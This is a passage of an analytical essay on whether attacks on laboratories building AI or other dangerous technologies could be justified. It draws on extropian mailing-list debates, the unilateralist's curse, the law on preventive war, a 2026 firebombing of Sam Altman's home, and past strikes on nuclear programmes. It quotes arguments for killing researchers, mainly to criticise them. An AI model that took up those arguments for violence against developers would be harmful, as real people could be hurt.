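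The same caution applies to anyone who wants to bomb the project. Premise 3 is too weak, because an attacker has to be right about the effect of the strike as well as the danger of the project. Suppose an attacker expects a strike to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but sees a 10% chance that they have misjudged how survivors and rivals would react, in which case the strike would raise the risk by ten points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1 percentage points. The strike would therefore make extinction more likely on average, even though the attacker was 90% sure it would reduce the risk.

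## Who may judge and who may be attacked

Somebody has to decide whether 90% confidence is enough to fire a missile, and Premise 5 is that someone has the right to judge this for everyone else. Leitl wanted the people deciding to be careful and to ask for several opinions, but he never explained what would give them that right. Yudkowsky thought that if Leitl had it, everyone else did too.

### A rule that anyone could use

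Leitl wanted uploading to come before AI, but other people feared uploads more. On October 1, 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that under Leitl's rule, anyone who distrusted uploads and thought AI was safer could stop an upload project by "killing as many people as necessary". Leitl might have been among the victims, since uploading would need the molecular circuitry he wanted to build. Yudkowsky asked whether a world that worked like this would handle new technologies better than a nonviolent one. He added a *Calvin and Hobbes* cartoon in which Calvin declares that the end justifies the means. Hobbes then pushes him into a mud hole to get past, and Calvin protests that he meant it only for himself.

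Philosophers call this kind of test universalization. A person who claims a right has to ask what would happen if everyone in the same position had the same right.

Leitl could have replied that his rule permits attacks only on technologies that really could end humanity. If two people disagree about whether uploads or AI are the real danger, they might not both be right, so the rule might not permit both to kill. This reply is logically sound but useless in practice, because both will think they are right. People can only follow a rule that depends on something they can check, such as a court's decision, and Leitl's rule depends on the fact they disagree about.

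Leitl did not try this reply. He accepted that others might kill under his rule if they were sure enough, so he was at least more consistent than Calvin. But under that rule, the supporters of each technology would have permission to attack the supporters of the others, and a reason to attack first.

He could have limited the rule to governments that owned nuclear weapons, of which there were about eight in 2000. That would have greatly reduced the number of possible attackers, but he would have had to explain why owning nuclear weapons qualifies a government to assess a laboratory. Several of those governments also regarded one another as the main danger.

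### Trusting the builders

Yudkowsky would have left the decision to whoever could build the AI. He expected one group to create one mind, and that mind to create the Singularity. He agreed that people who have to go on living together need votes and laws, but he saw the first AI as a one-time engineering decision and thought politics would lower the chance of getting it right. He considered the experience and wisdom to create an AI a better qualification than the ability to use force. He said he would trust Drexler, for example, and would assume that any AI programmer meant well until they showed otherwise, adding, "After all, it's not like I have a choice."

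Hanson noticed that Yudkowsky had been much less trusting a week earlier, when discussing the EarthWeb, a proposed network that would pool many people's judgement, partly through betting markets. Yudkowsky had objected that it could make stupid mistakes on emotional issues. Hanson called his preference for scientists "the Spock theory of who to trust", after the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*. He argued that if people believed scientists knew best, they would not bet against them, and scientists would in effect run the market, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to impose that result on people who might not choose it.

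Yudkowsky answered that he didn't trust scientists to run anything, and that building a Friendly AI was not "running" the world. He guessed that about 80% of AI scientists had benevolent intentions, compared with 70% of people on the street. He treated competence as a separate matter, and would trust only a team that had succeeded in building an AI. He wrote that humanity would be doomed if it had to rely on a thousand teams to build a thousand AIs.

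His figures imply more risk than he seems to have thought. If the leader of the only project has an 80% chance of meaning well, there is a 20% chance that someone with bad intentions sets the goals of the most powerful mind on Earth. With three independent projects, the chance that all three leaders mean well is 0.8³, or 51%, and with ten it is 11%. The makers of an AI may also be unable to give it safe goals, because that may take different skills from building it.

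Hanson's complaint is therefore valid, though he put it rudely. Everyone would have to live with a decision that hardly anyone had helped to make. Leitl's attackers would also impose their judgement on everyone else, and they would kill people to do it.

### Grading research and grading people

Samantha Atkins doubted that anyone knew enough to make such a decision. She told Leitl that he acted as if he could "grade utterly" what was safe and unsafe, and then protect the world by destroying everything unsafe. Leitl replied, "Of course not", and said he hoped he would not make too many mistakes on the wrong side. Atkins quoted the exchange on October 5.

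Her objection is too strong if it means that nobody may act without perfect knowledge. Regulators routinely grade research and sometimes get it wrong. But a funding agency that wrongly refuses a grant can approve it the next year, while the deaths from a mistaken missile strike are permanent, so grading used to justify a strike has to be much more reliable.

To show "how truly evil" he was, Leitl also proposed an early screening programme to find the rare brilliant but pathological individuals and lock them up. But suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of the world's 10 million scientists would destroy humanity if they could, and that a test correctly classifies 99% of people. It would find nearly all of the ten, but would also flag about 100,000 harmless scientists.

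Atkins had a different objection, that sane people also make extremely dangerous decisions without foreseeing the consequences. She preferred open research because colleagues could then recognise dangerous work, and the occasional near-psychotic researcher, early. Open publication can also spread dangerous methods, as Joy feared, but researchers in hiding would escape this check altogether.

### The same argument from the other side

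In an April 2002 thread on the list, "The Morality of Extremism", the people under threat were opponents of technology. Mike Lorrey asked what extropians would be willing to do, if all else failed, to save humanity from "Luddites", by which he meant campaigners against cloning, genetic engineering, cryonics and similar technologies. He argued that anyone who got life-saving technology banned was using the force of government to kill people. Lorrey (2002) wrote, "Death by pen is no different than death by bullet." He thought there was a more than 90% chance that half the human race would die if the Luddites won.

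Harvey Newstrom replied that defence requires an attack to defend against. He said the Luddites were also trying to save lives, and most had not committed any violence. Lorrey answered that people could strike first in some cases, such as by shooting someone who was pointing a gun, a killer lying in wait, or someone who threatened to use a nuclear weapon but had not yet produced it. Each case is further from an actual attack than the one before, but all involve a person who intends to kill, unlike a lobbyist against cloning.

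Newstrom then argued from Lorrey's own belief that gun control had already caused 100 million deaths in the twentieth century. If that entitled people to assassinate legislators, Newstrom said, Lorrey should already support doing so, and if something held him back in that case, it should also hold him back in future ones. Lorrey responded by accusing past and present members of Congress of treason.

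Lorrey was not planning an attack. He said force was not his first or second option, and he liked Newstrom's suggestions of fighting the laws, moving abroad or working in secret. He also offered to work full time on a peaceful publicity campaign if somebody provided $75,000 to $100,000. Newstrom thought the question of what to do "if all else fails" was a trick because it assumes that only violence is left. He added that suicide bombers also claim to have no other option left.

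Leitl expected billions of deaths if a dangerous technology arrived, while Lorrey expected them if useful technologies failed to arrive. Together, their arguments could make targets of both a technology's developers and the people trying to ban it. Lorrey thought the decisive years might be 2005 to 2010, but he did not expect the mass deaths until the middle or later part of the century. Acting on his forecast would have meant killing people decades before anyone could check whether it was right.

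### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) why there would be too many attacks on laboratories even if everyone who might attack one were intelligent, well informed and kind. If each person can act alone, an attack needs only one person in favour, and the person most in favour is also the most likely to have overestimated the danger.

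The chance of a mistaken attack grows with the number of people who may decide to launch one, just as the chance of a disaster grows with the number of risky projects. If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging a harmless project badly enough to attack it, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Requiring several people to agree helps a great deal, but it can also prevent action against a real danger. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that each person has a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous project.

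| How many of the 20 must agree | Chance of attacking a harmless project | Chance of attacking a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 98% |
| 11 | About 1 in 2 billion | 13% |

Judging by the middle row, Leitl's wish for second, third and fourth opinions looks very sensible. But the calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, and members of one mailing list read the same books and may all be wrong for the same reason. An attacker can also keep asking people until three agree, and nothing physically stops an attacker with the means from acting without their agreement.

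Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could consult the others, follow the majority, or leave the decision to an institution. They should also treat other people's inaction as evidence. If 19 equally informed people have looked at a laboratory and left it alone, the twentieth should wonder what the others noticed, just as the winner of an auction has reason to suspect that they paid too much because everyone else bid less.

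The unilateralist's curse also applies to researchers, which supports Leitl's argument. If 20 laboratories can each run a dangerous experiment, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Yudkowsky's advice to trust the builders doesn't protect against that. So no laboratory or attacker should decide alone, which supports a common authority over both.

### Bostrom's last resort

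Bostrom had earlier defended unilateral action by states, in a section of *Existential Risks* (2002) headed "Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". He imagined that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision. In this scenario, dangerous replicators are much easier to make than a defence against them, and plans for the replicators may already be on the internet. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, so eventually a hostile state, a hate group or a lone psychopath will destroy the biosphere.

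He thought the only option would be to control the technology until the defences were in place. The rules could allow assemblers but would temporarily limit their use and require thorough monitoring. He hoped most countries would join willingly. The others would face pressure and, if all persuasion failed, force or the threat of it. He wanted the force to be no greater than necessary, and suggested it might be right to compensate the people of the offending country, since many would bear little or no blame.

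Bostrom thought a country's decision to go ahead without enough regulation must itself count as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He can therefore describe a strike on that country as a response to aggression, but lawyers would still call it preventive.

His position is much more restrained than Leitl's, because he would try persuasion first and would require a high probability of catastrophe before acting. But he made the case easier by stipulating what the coalition knows. Real governments would have to work out from incomplete intelligence how close a rival was, how good the defences were, and whether further talks were hopeless. The coalition would also judge its own case, since it would probably include the country with the first assembler.

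The philosopher Émile Torres spent about a decade promoting longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a top moral priority, and later became a fierce critic of it. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres wrote that Bostrom wanted to keep "preemptive aggression" available to protect "our posthuman future". The claim about preemption is roughly right, although Bostrom wrote of preemptive action and applied the word "aggression" to the other side. The claim about a posthuman future is misleading about this passage, in which the danger is a destroyed biosphere and Bostrom's stated reason for force is to prevent the destruction of humankind.

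Torres also described existential risks as events that would permanently prevent a techno-utopian world. That leaves out extinction, the first half of Bostrom's definition. The second half gives Torres some support, because it covers a permanent halt to technical progress. Bostrom did not say that states could use force to prevent such a halt, but he also did not explain why the argument would not justify force.

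Torres's best example comes from Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons*. The CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity, and the president considers killing everyone in the country. This would be absurd if the president counted only people now alive, since the expected loss is 8,000 lives, a millionth of eight billion, and Germany has more than 80 million people. The president would be tempted only if he also counted the enormous future populations that Bostrom estimated. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom demanded a high probability and no more force than necessary, which would rule out the attack. But the same paper's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster, contains no such limits, though Bostrom did say that it was not an absolute principle and that other moral objectives exist.

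### When states may strike first

The classic legal test comes from a raid in December 1837. A British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels, and at least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain's use of force also had to be reasonable and not excessive.

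A strike on a research laboratory would nearly always fail this test. Leitl expected the dangerous technologies to be decades away and wanted attackers to avoid haste, so by his own account they would have plenty of time to deliberate. Even the coalition Bostrom describes has time to negotiate before it attacks.

The United Nations Charter bans force between states except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Security Council authorises it. Many lawyers think a state may also act against an imminent attack, but very few accept self-defence against a more distant danger. A high-level UN panel advised in 2004 that a state worried about such a danger should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force.

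Michael Walzer used a looser test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). A state may strike first if its opponent clearly intends to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer thought Israel met these conditions in 1967, when Egypt had massed troops on its border. A laboratory building a seed AI might meet the conditions about preparation and waiting, but its staff would not intend to hurt anyone. A group building a plague to kill people would meet all three conditions.

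The philosopher David Luban considered a more permissive rule in *Preventive War* (2004). He feared that a general right to preventive war would make wars far too common, since two hostile neighbours could each cite the other's weapons as grounds for attack, and each would know that the other had the same right. This is Yudkowsky's universalization argument applied to governments. Luban allowed a narrow exception for action against "rogue states" that were building up their capacity to attack, by which he meant states with a militaristic policy, an ideology that favours violence and a record of using it. His exception would not cover a company or university that might cause an accident.

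A supporter of Leitl could answer that all these tests assume a visible enemy. People normally wait until an attack is imminent because they still have other choices before then. If the last step to a runaway AI is as sudden as Joy feared, the final chance to prevent it may come long before anyone sees a danger. This gives some reason to doubt that imminence is the right test for this kind of threat. But the attacker would still have to show that nothing except force could work, and the risk of missing the final chance is not enough to show that.

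### Whether the researchers are fair targets

Even if a state may strike first, it still needs a justification for killing the people at the site it attacks. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, including scientists at AI companies, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that people make themselves liable to defensive killing, meaning that it would not wrong them, when they are morally responsible for an unjustified threat to others. They need not intend any harm. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads towards a pedestrian. The driver is not to blame, but she chose an activity she knew carried a small risk to other people. McMahan concludes that the pedestrian may kill her if there is no other way to survive.

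This is the best argument on Leitl's side when it is applied to researchers. People who know their project could kill everyone and continue without asking anyone's permission are taking a far greater risk with other people's lives than a careful driver. Being civilians would not necessarily protect them. In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan suggested that executives of the United Fruit Company might have been liable to attack for their part in bringing about the 1954 coup in Guatemala, if killing them would have prevented it.

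But the driver's car is already heading for the pedestrian, and the executives wanted the coup. On McMahan's view, somebody's sincere belief in a threat that does not exist does not make other people liable for it. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 16, in 15 cases out of 16 the attacker would kill researchers whose work was never going to cause one. Critics of McMahan doubt that even the careful driver is liable, since she has done nothing wrong and was simply unlucky.

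The method of attack also matters, because a warhead would kill cleaners, visitors and the whole neighbourhood, none of whom would be responsible for the project. Leitl's comparison included only "dead researchers who wouldn't listen", which makes the victims sound more responsible than most of them would be.

The remaining argument is that killing innocent people can sometimes be the lesser evil. McMahan accepts this in principle, and Walzer allows something similar in a "supreme emergency", such as Britain's position when a Nazi victory seemed close. Walzer requires the danger to be imminent as well as terrible. The death of humanity is terrible enough, but in 2000 no laboratory was close to causing it. A lesser-evil argument also depends on the strike preventing the greater evil, so the doubts about whether the attackers have understood its effects apply here too.

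### Yudkowsky's changes of mind

Yudkowsky has taken several positions on premise 5. In September 1999, in a thread about his proposal that nobody should start suppressing dangerous technologies, he wrote that if Zyvex developed nanotechnology, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world to prevent anyone else from getting it". He thought someone should have done the same with nuclear weapons. He explained that people can normally gang up on anyone who starts a fight, but that the first user of nanotechnology might wipe out everybody else. Another member said that "control freaks" like Yudkowsky scared him most about the future.

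A year later he told Leitl to minimise coercion and trust the builders. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he wanted force used only against a technology he thought no one could live with, not against the one he hoped to build.

By 2023 Yudkowsky thought that no one knew how to build a superintelligence safely. In *TIME* that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. To enforce it, he wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to accept some risk of nuclear war. His argument in 2000 that a single team making a single decision did not need laws helps explain the change. Several companies now release one powerful model after another, so by his own reasoning there is a case for law.

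Torres found the new position horrifying. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent such an AI, he answered that enough should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply. Torres calculated that this could mean more than eight billion deaths. Yudkowsky was describing the most deaths he would consider better than extinction, not proposing to kill that many people. But the question was about deaths that were "allowed", so the implication Torres drew was already in the exchange.

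Torres quotes another answer that is harder to reconcile with a belief in law. Asked whether he would have supported bombing the virus laboratory in Wuhan in 2019, Yudkowsky put the chance that it had killed a few million people at roughly 50%, and wrote that if he could bomb it secretly, "I probably do and then throw up a lot". A secret bombing on a 50% suspicion is what he had objected to in 2000, though he was imagining a trip in a time machine, and jokes about hypotheticals are poor evidence of anyone's plans.

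### The attack of April 2026

Prosecutors say that on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Fortune (2026) reported that court documents described him as an opponent of AI who had written about "our impending extinction". Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) adds that he was carrying a text defending the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors.

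San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted murder and other crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and he also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty in state court in May. Associated Press' *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* quotes his public defender, who blamed a mental health crisis and said the defendant had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. A judge set a date for his preliminary hearing on July 8, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If the allegations are true, he acted on something close to Leitl's principle without first getting the second, third and fourth opinions that Leitl included in it.

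Exame also describes a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It found that opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but it found no sign of a coordinated campaign. The study covers one other attack, a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Residents had objected to the project over water, power and pollution, so there is little reason to connect the shooting with fears of extinction.

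*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley accused critics of AI of inspiring the violence. Yudkowsky, who had told Leitl in 2000 that merely talking about nuclear strikes could make life less pleasant for everyone, now had to answer a similar charge. He published a long essay on April 13, three days after the attack.

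Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, condemned the attack and argued that private violence would fail because AI development would continue without Altman. He wanted Altman to have nothing to fear except ordinary legal force, which Altman could predict and avoid by obeying the law. He denied ever calling for nuclear strikes and praised the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He said his sentence in *TIME* referred to states protecting a ban that was already working, not to someone with a truck bomb. He thought leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, but that a society cannot let the chance of a violent reaction stop people from discussing a danger.

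He was right that warning of a danger is different from telling people to attack someone. But somebody who hears that everyone will die and that governments are doing nothing may conclude that the usual rules no longer apply. One reader of the essay made nearly that argument, agreeing that predictable punishment is better than vigilante attacks but disputing that only states can provide it. The reader cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament claimed to be defending the law against the king. Another reader thought political violence makes sense only where people have no alternative, such as elections. The comparison with Parliament is weak in any case, because Parliament was a representative body with rules and public debates, and a lone attacker has none of these. The unilateralist's curse also applies most strongly to people who act alone.

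### Private attackers, states and treaties

These cases involve very different kinds of force, though writers on both sides often run them together.

| | Private attack | Strike by a state or coalition | Enforcement under an agreed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the danger | The attacker | The attacking governments | The body that the law names |
| Warning to the developer | Usually none | Possibly a demand or an ultimatum | A published rule |
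| How the developer can object | Not at all | Through diplomacy | Through courts or treaty procedures |
| Legal basis | None | Self-defence, or authority from the Security Council | Consent of the countries that joined |

Premise 5 fails for private attackers, because they have no authority over anyone else and could not safely let others use the rule they would need. The premise is doubtful for a state that acts alone, except against an imminent attack. An agreed law best answers Yudkowsky's objection of 2000, because everyone can follow the same rule without agreeing about which technology is worst. It also partly answers Hanson's objection, since people outside the laboratories have some say.

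But treaties bind only the countries that accept them. In *TIME*, Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes partly for use against countries outside the agreement. If the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence and then bombed a data centre in a third country that had refused to join, their treaty would not make the strike lawful. They would need the Security Council's approval, which Britain, France or Russia could veto, or they would have to claim self-defence and explain why the data centre amounted to an imminent attack. Without either, they would, like Bostrom's coalition, be using force against a country that had never accepted their right to judge.

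## Whether force would work, and what was proposed instead

Even if someone had every right to bomb a laboratory, the bombing would still have to achieve something. Premise 6 is that force would stop the dangerous work and that nothing milder would. The extropians argued about both claims in September 1999, a year before Leitl mentioned warheads.

### The nonsuppression thread

Edwin Evans had asked on the list whether anyone would object if governments banned the sale of assemblers, or even of atomic force microscopes, which use a fine tip to detect single atoms. He thought a law might be quite effective because developing nanotechnology would take a lot of money and organisation, and that regulation would only get harder later. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, objected that people who feared different technologies might be so busy sabotaging one another that one of those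 technologies killed them all. He also argued that the work would continue in secret. Iraq might get nanotechnology before the United States, or an AI project might have to hide from outsiders who could have corrected its mistakes.

He also expected panic about one technology to spread to others. Anyone who frightened politicians about nanotechnology would soon have them reading about AI and uploading, and would end up with a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". He admitted that he was tempted to seek regulation himself, writing that if the people who feared AI got it regulated, he might have no choice but to push for rules on nanotechnology.

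By January 2000 this had become one of his rules for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Suppose one camp wants AI and fears nanotechnology, while the other wants nanotechnology and fears AI. With invented scores, their choices look like this:

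| | Nanotechnology camp leaves AI alone | Nanotechnology camp suppresses AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI camp leaves nanotechnology alone | 3 each | AI camp 0, nanotechnology camp 4 |
| AI camp suppresses nanotechnology | AI camp 4, nanotechnology camp 0 | 1 each |

Each camp scores higher by suppressing, whatever the other does, so both suppress and score 1 each, when they would score 3 each if neither did. A shared promise not to start suppressing would prevent this.

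But a score of 3 is based on the assumption that humanity can survive both technologies, and the people in the argument did not believe that. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short planetwide war, and hoped to build AI before it arrived. A member who signed as den Otter, whose call to monitor and curb AI had started the quarrel, thought AI would kill everyone. He agreed that sabotage would probably be fatal, "but so would letting you do your AI thing". If he was right about AI, the promise would protect a project that would kill everyone.

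The rule also had an exception. Yudkowsky considered any project that deliberately acted against one's own technology a legitimate target, and each camp could easily decide that the other had acted first.

His remaining reason was doubt about his own judgement. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres, and asked how he could know that building an AI's hardware would not require nanotechnology research. This is the molecular-circuitry problem again, and it is a difficulty for anyone who thinks they can stop one branch of research without affecting others.

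### Nuclear weapons as a counterexample

Den Otter called all this defeatist. Suppressing the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, he wrote, and without it "we" would probably not be here. Yudkowsky gave way on this point and narrowed his claim: trying to suppress the creation of a technology only does more damage, but suppressing its proliferation is fine. (His wish for Zyvex to conquer the world was an application of this distinction.)

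The nuclear record partly supports each of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Treaties, inspections, export controls and American security guarantees evidently slowed the spread a great deal, but they did not stop it, and with an Armageddon-class technology a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Den Otter then objected, more persuasively, that AI and nanotechnology are much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, so the only good way to prevent their spread is to delay their creation for as long as possible. Yudkowsky's distinction holds only if others can still be kept from a technology after somebody has it. This is possible when the technology requires enriched uranium, but not when a published design is enough to build it.

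Den Otter did not expect laws to hold back the research, and certainly did not expect the American military to obey a civilian ban. He hoped to persuade individual scientists, pointing out that many of those who built the atomic bomb regretted it. But their regret came after the work was done. Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience before it finished, and he left after learning that Germany had no bomb. For researchers whom no argument could reach, den Otter joked about a "Zombie Gun", which suggests that he had a less peaceful plan in case persuasion failed.

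### Uranium plants and basements

Clint O'Dell predicted that people would carry on in their basements, and Bradbury explained why this was more likely for some technologies than for others. Mining and concentrating uranium takes large, expensive plants, and a useful rocket has a minimum size, so outsiders can see both. In biotechnology and nanotechnology, the materials, space and costs all shrink with time. He doubted that anyone could draw up a list of restricted equipment, because the list would have to keep growing. He had been amazed to hear that a couple of scientists, he believed at Moscow State University, had built an atomic force microscope during the worst of Russia's financial collapse.

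This is the most useful contribution to the thread, since it makes the prospects for force depend on something people can measure. If attackers have a chance q of finding each site that matters, and the sites are hidden independently, then

chance of finding all n sites = qⁿ

With q at 90%, an attacker has a 90% chance of finding a single plant but only a 12% chance of finding all of 20 basements. Those odds are close to useless against a weapon that could be finished in any one surviving basement.

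### Leitl's enforcement measures

A year later, Leitl's answer to the problem of the basements was mostly detection and containment. The message in which he wrote of nuking facilities also described how to catch an evolving worm on the internet. An infected machine sends out varied packets as it looks for a way into other machines. Some of the machines it reaches begin doing the same a little later, and simple traffic analysis can detect the pattern. Once the worm finds a method that works on a given type of system, it will keep using the same packet, which defenders can then filter out in transit. He also wanted to divide the network into segments and to restore infected machines remotely to a clean state. The worm would adapt, but these defences would hinder it.

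These measures are sensible, and network defenders use versions of all of them, but they help only after somebody has released the worm. To find its author beforehand, the police would have to look inside private computers. Brian Atkins asked whether the government was going to watch every line of code that every hacker typed. Leitl asked in reply how much hardware the average hacker would have in 2020. When Atkins added that he hoped for strong encryption and electronic privacy by then, Leitl wrote "We hope," although that privacy would hide the work he wanted to stop.

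His severe penalties have a similar weakness, because they deter only people who expect to be around to suffer them. If a plague or a runaway AI kills everyone, nobody is left to punish whoever made it, and someone who wants that result does not care about punishment. The law would have to punish preparation instead, but in dual-use research, preparation looks much like ordinary work. Penalties would still deter careless or ambitious researchers, who probably far outnumber murderous ones.

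All this was meant to last for a limited period, but Samantha Atkins could not see when it would end, and she doubted it could work without the support of researchers and the public. She accepted some safeguards but wanted people to exhaust positive means first. She warned that if ordinary people understood only the part about superhuman minds, they would march in the streets with torches, because they would have heard nothing about how they would look after their children. Leitl liked the idea but thought people would not wait long for their reward. She answered that the Soviet Union had sold people on delayed gratification for generations, an odd precedent for winning public support because the Soviet Union punished citizens who refused to go along.

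The recombinant-DNA pause supports her main point, since it held without police because the scientists concerned had agreed to it. But it ended within months, so it is poor evidence about restraint that must last for decades.

### Osirak

Nobody on the list looked at what happened when states attacked one another's weapons research. The best-known case is Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in under two minutes, before it began operating. Former officials have credited the raid with delaying an Iraqi bomb by as much as 15 years.

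Israel had tried covert methods first. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, recounts that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in April 1979, damaging the reactor cores, and may have murdered an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers who worked for Iraq's programme. If they did, this was a campaign against the developers of a feared technology, and it did not stop the project.

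Reiter, writing in 2005, doubted that the bombing had delayed anything much. His first reason was that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. A very sophisticated bomb needs about five kilograms, and the estimates of what the reactor could produce differed widely:

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
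| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7½ months |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more doubtful, and thought a single warhead would likely take 10 to 30 years even if Iraq evaded every inspection. Israel, which carried out the attack, had the highest estimate of the threat, as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse. It also had the most to lose if the lower estimates were wrong.

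Cheating would also have been difficult. Reiter reports that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods in and out of the pool, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. It would also have used extra uranium, which France supplied and could cut off. France was already trying to switch Iraq to a fuel that could not be used directly in a bomb. Roger Richter, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iraq could have evaded the inspections, and Iraq did keep inspectors out for some months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the agency later accounted for all the fuel.

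How the raid affected Iraq's intentions is still disputed. According to Reiter, Saddam Hussein had ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, and after the raid he put more into the effort and hid it. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. On her account, the programme was badly run but had still brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb ten years later. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money. It cites what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds as an operation but makes the attacker less secure in the long run.

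Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, so defenders of Israel's 1981 raid can say that the slower route was slow enough. But that was partly luck, because no one planning the raid could have counted on Saddam invading Kuwait in 1990 and bringing a much larger war on himself. Without that invasion, the raid might have replaced a reactor with many French observers with a hidden programme ten times the size.

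### Other nuclear attacks, and Iran since 2025

Osirak is one case, and a famous one. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, surveys the occasions on which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds that such attacks are relatively rare. He and Sarah Kreps had earlier built a data set of the known cases from 1941 to 2000. Their statistical analysis found that a state was likelier to attack, or seriously consider attacking, a country it had fought before or one with a very autocratic government. This explains who attacks whom. Whether the attacks helped is a question about what came next:

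| Attack | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allies on German-held Norway, 1943–44 | Heavy-water plant at Vemork | The Germans restarted production within months of the first raid and gave up after later ones. They were never close to a bomb. |
| Iran on Iraq, 1980 | Osirak | Slight damage |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Osirak | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but ran a larger secret programme |
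| Iraq on Iran, 1984–88 | Unfinished power reactors at Bushehr | Heavy damage. Iran began seeking uranium centrifuges in the same years. |
| US-led coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Osirak's site and others | Much of the secret programme survived until inspectors found it |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Reactor at al-Kibar | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Enrichment plants and scientists | Severe damage, with the stock of enriched uranium unaccounted for |

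None of the four countries had built a nuclear weapon by the end of 2025, which is some evidence that force works. But Germany lost the war, and foreign inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme under the terms of a ceasefire. Syria is the clearest success. It had one reactor, built with North Korean help, and then fell into civil war.

Nobody can calculate a reliable success rate for preventive attacks, because there are so few cases and the attackers chose targets they thought they could hit. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a raid may halt a programme temporarily but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

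The 1991 Gulf War shows how much attackers can miss. According to the survey that the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began, but UN inspectors later found more than 20 sites. The US had complete control of the air but did not know where most of the sites were. The inspectors found them because they could enter the buildings and read the files.

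In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, according to one of its ambassadors. President Trump said the sites were obliterated. A leaked preliminary American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attack. That was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, based on the agency's figure of about 42 kilograms per bomb. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and in November 2025 inspectors still could not verify how much of the material had survived or where it was.

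The attackers destroyed costly machinery and much expertise, but they lost track of the most dangerous material. Whether the gain outweighed the loss depends on what Iran decided to do afterwards. Bombing cannot control that decision, and outsiders can hardly observe it without inspectors.

### Small laboratories and large data centres

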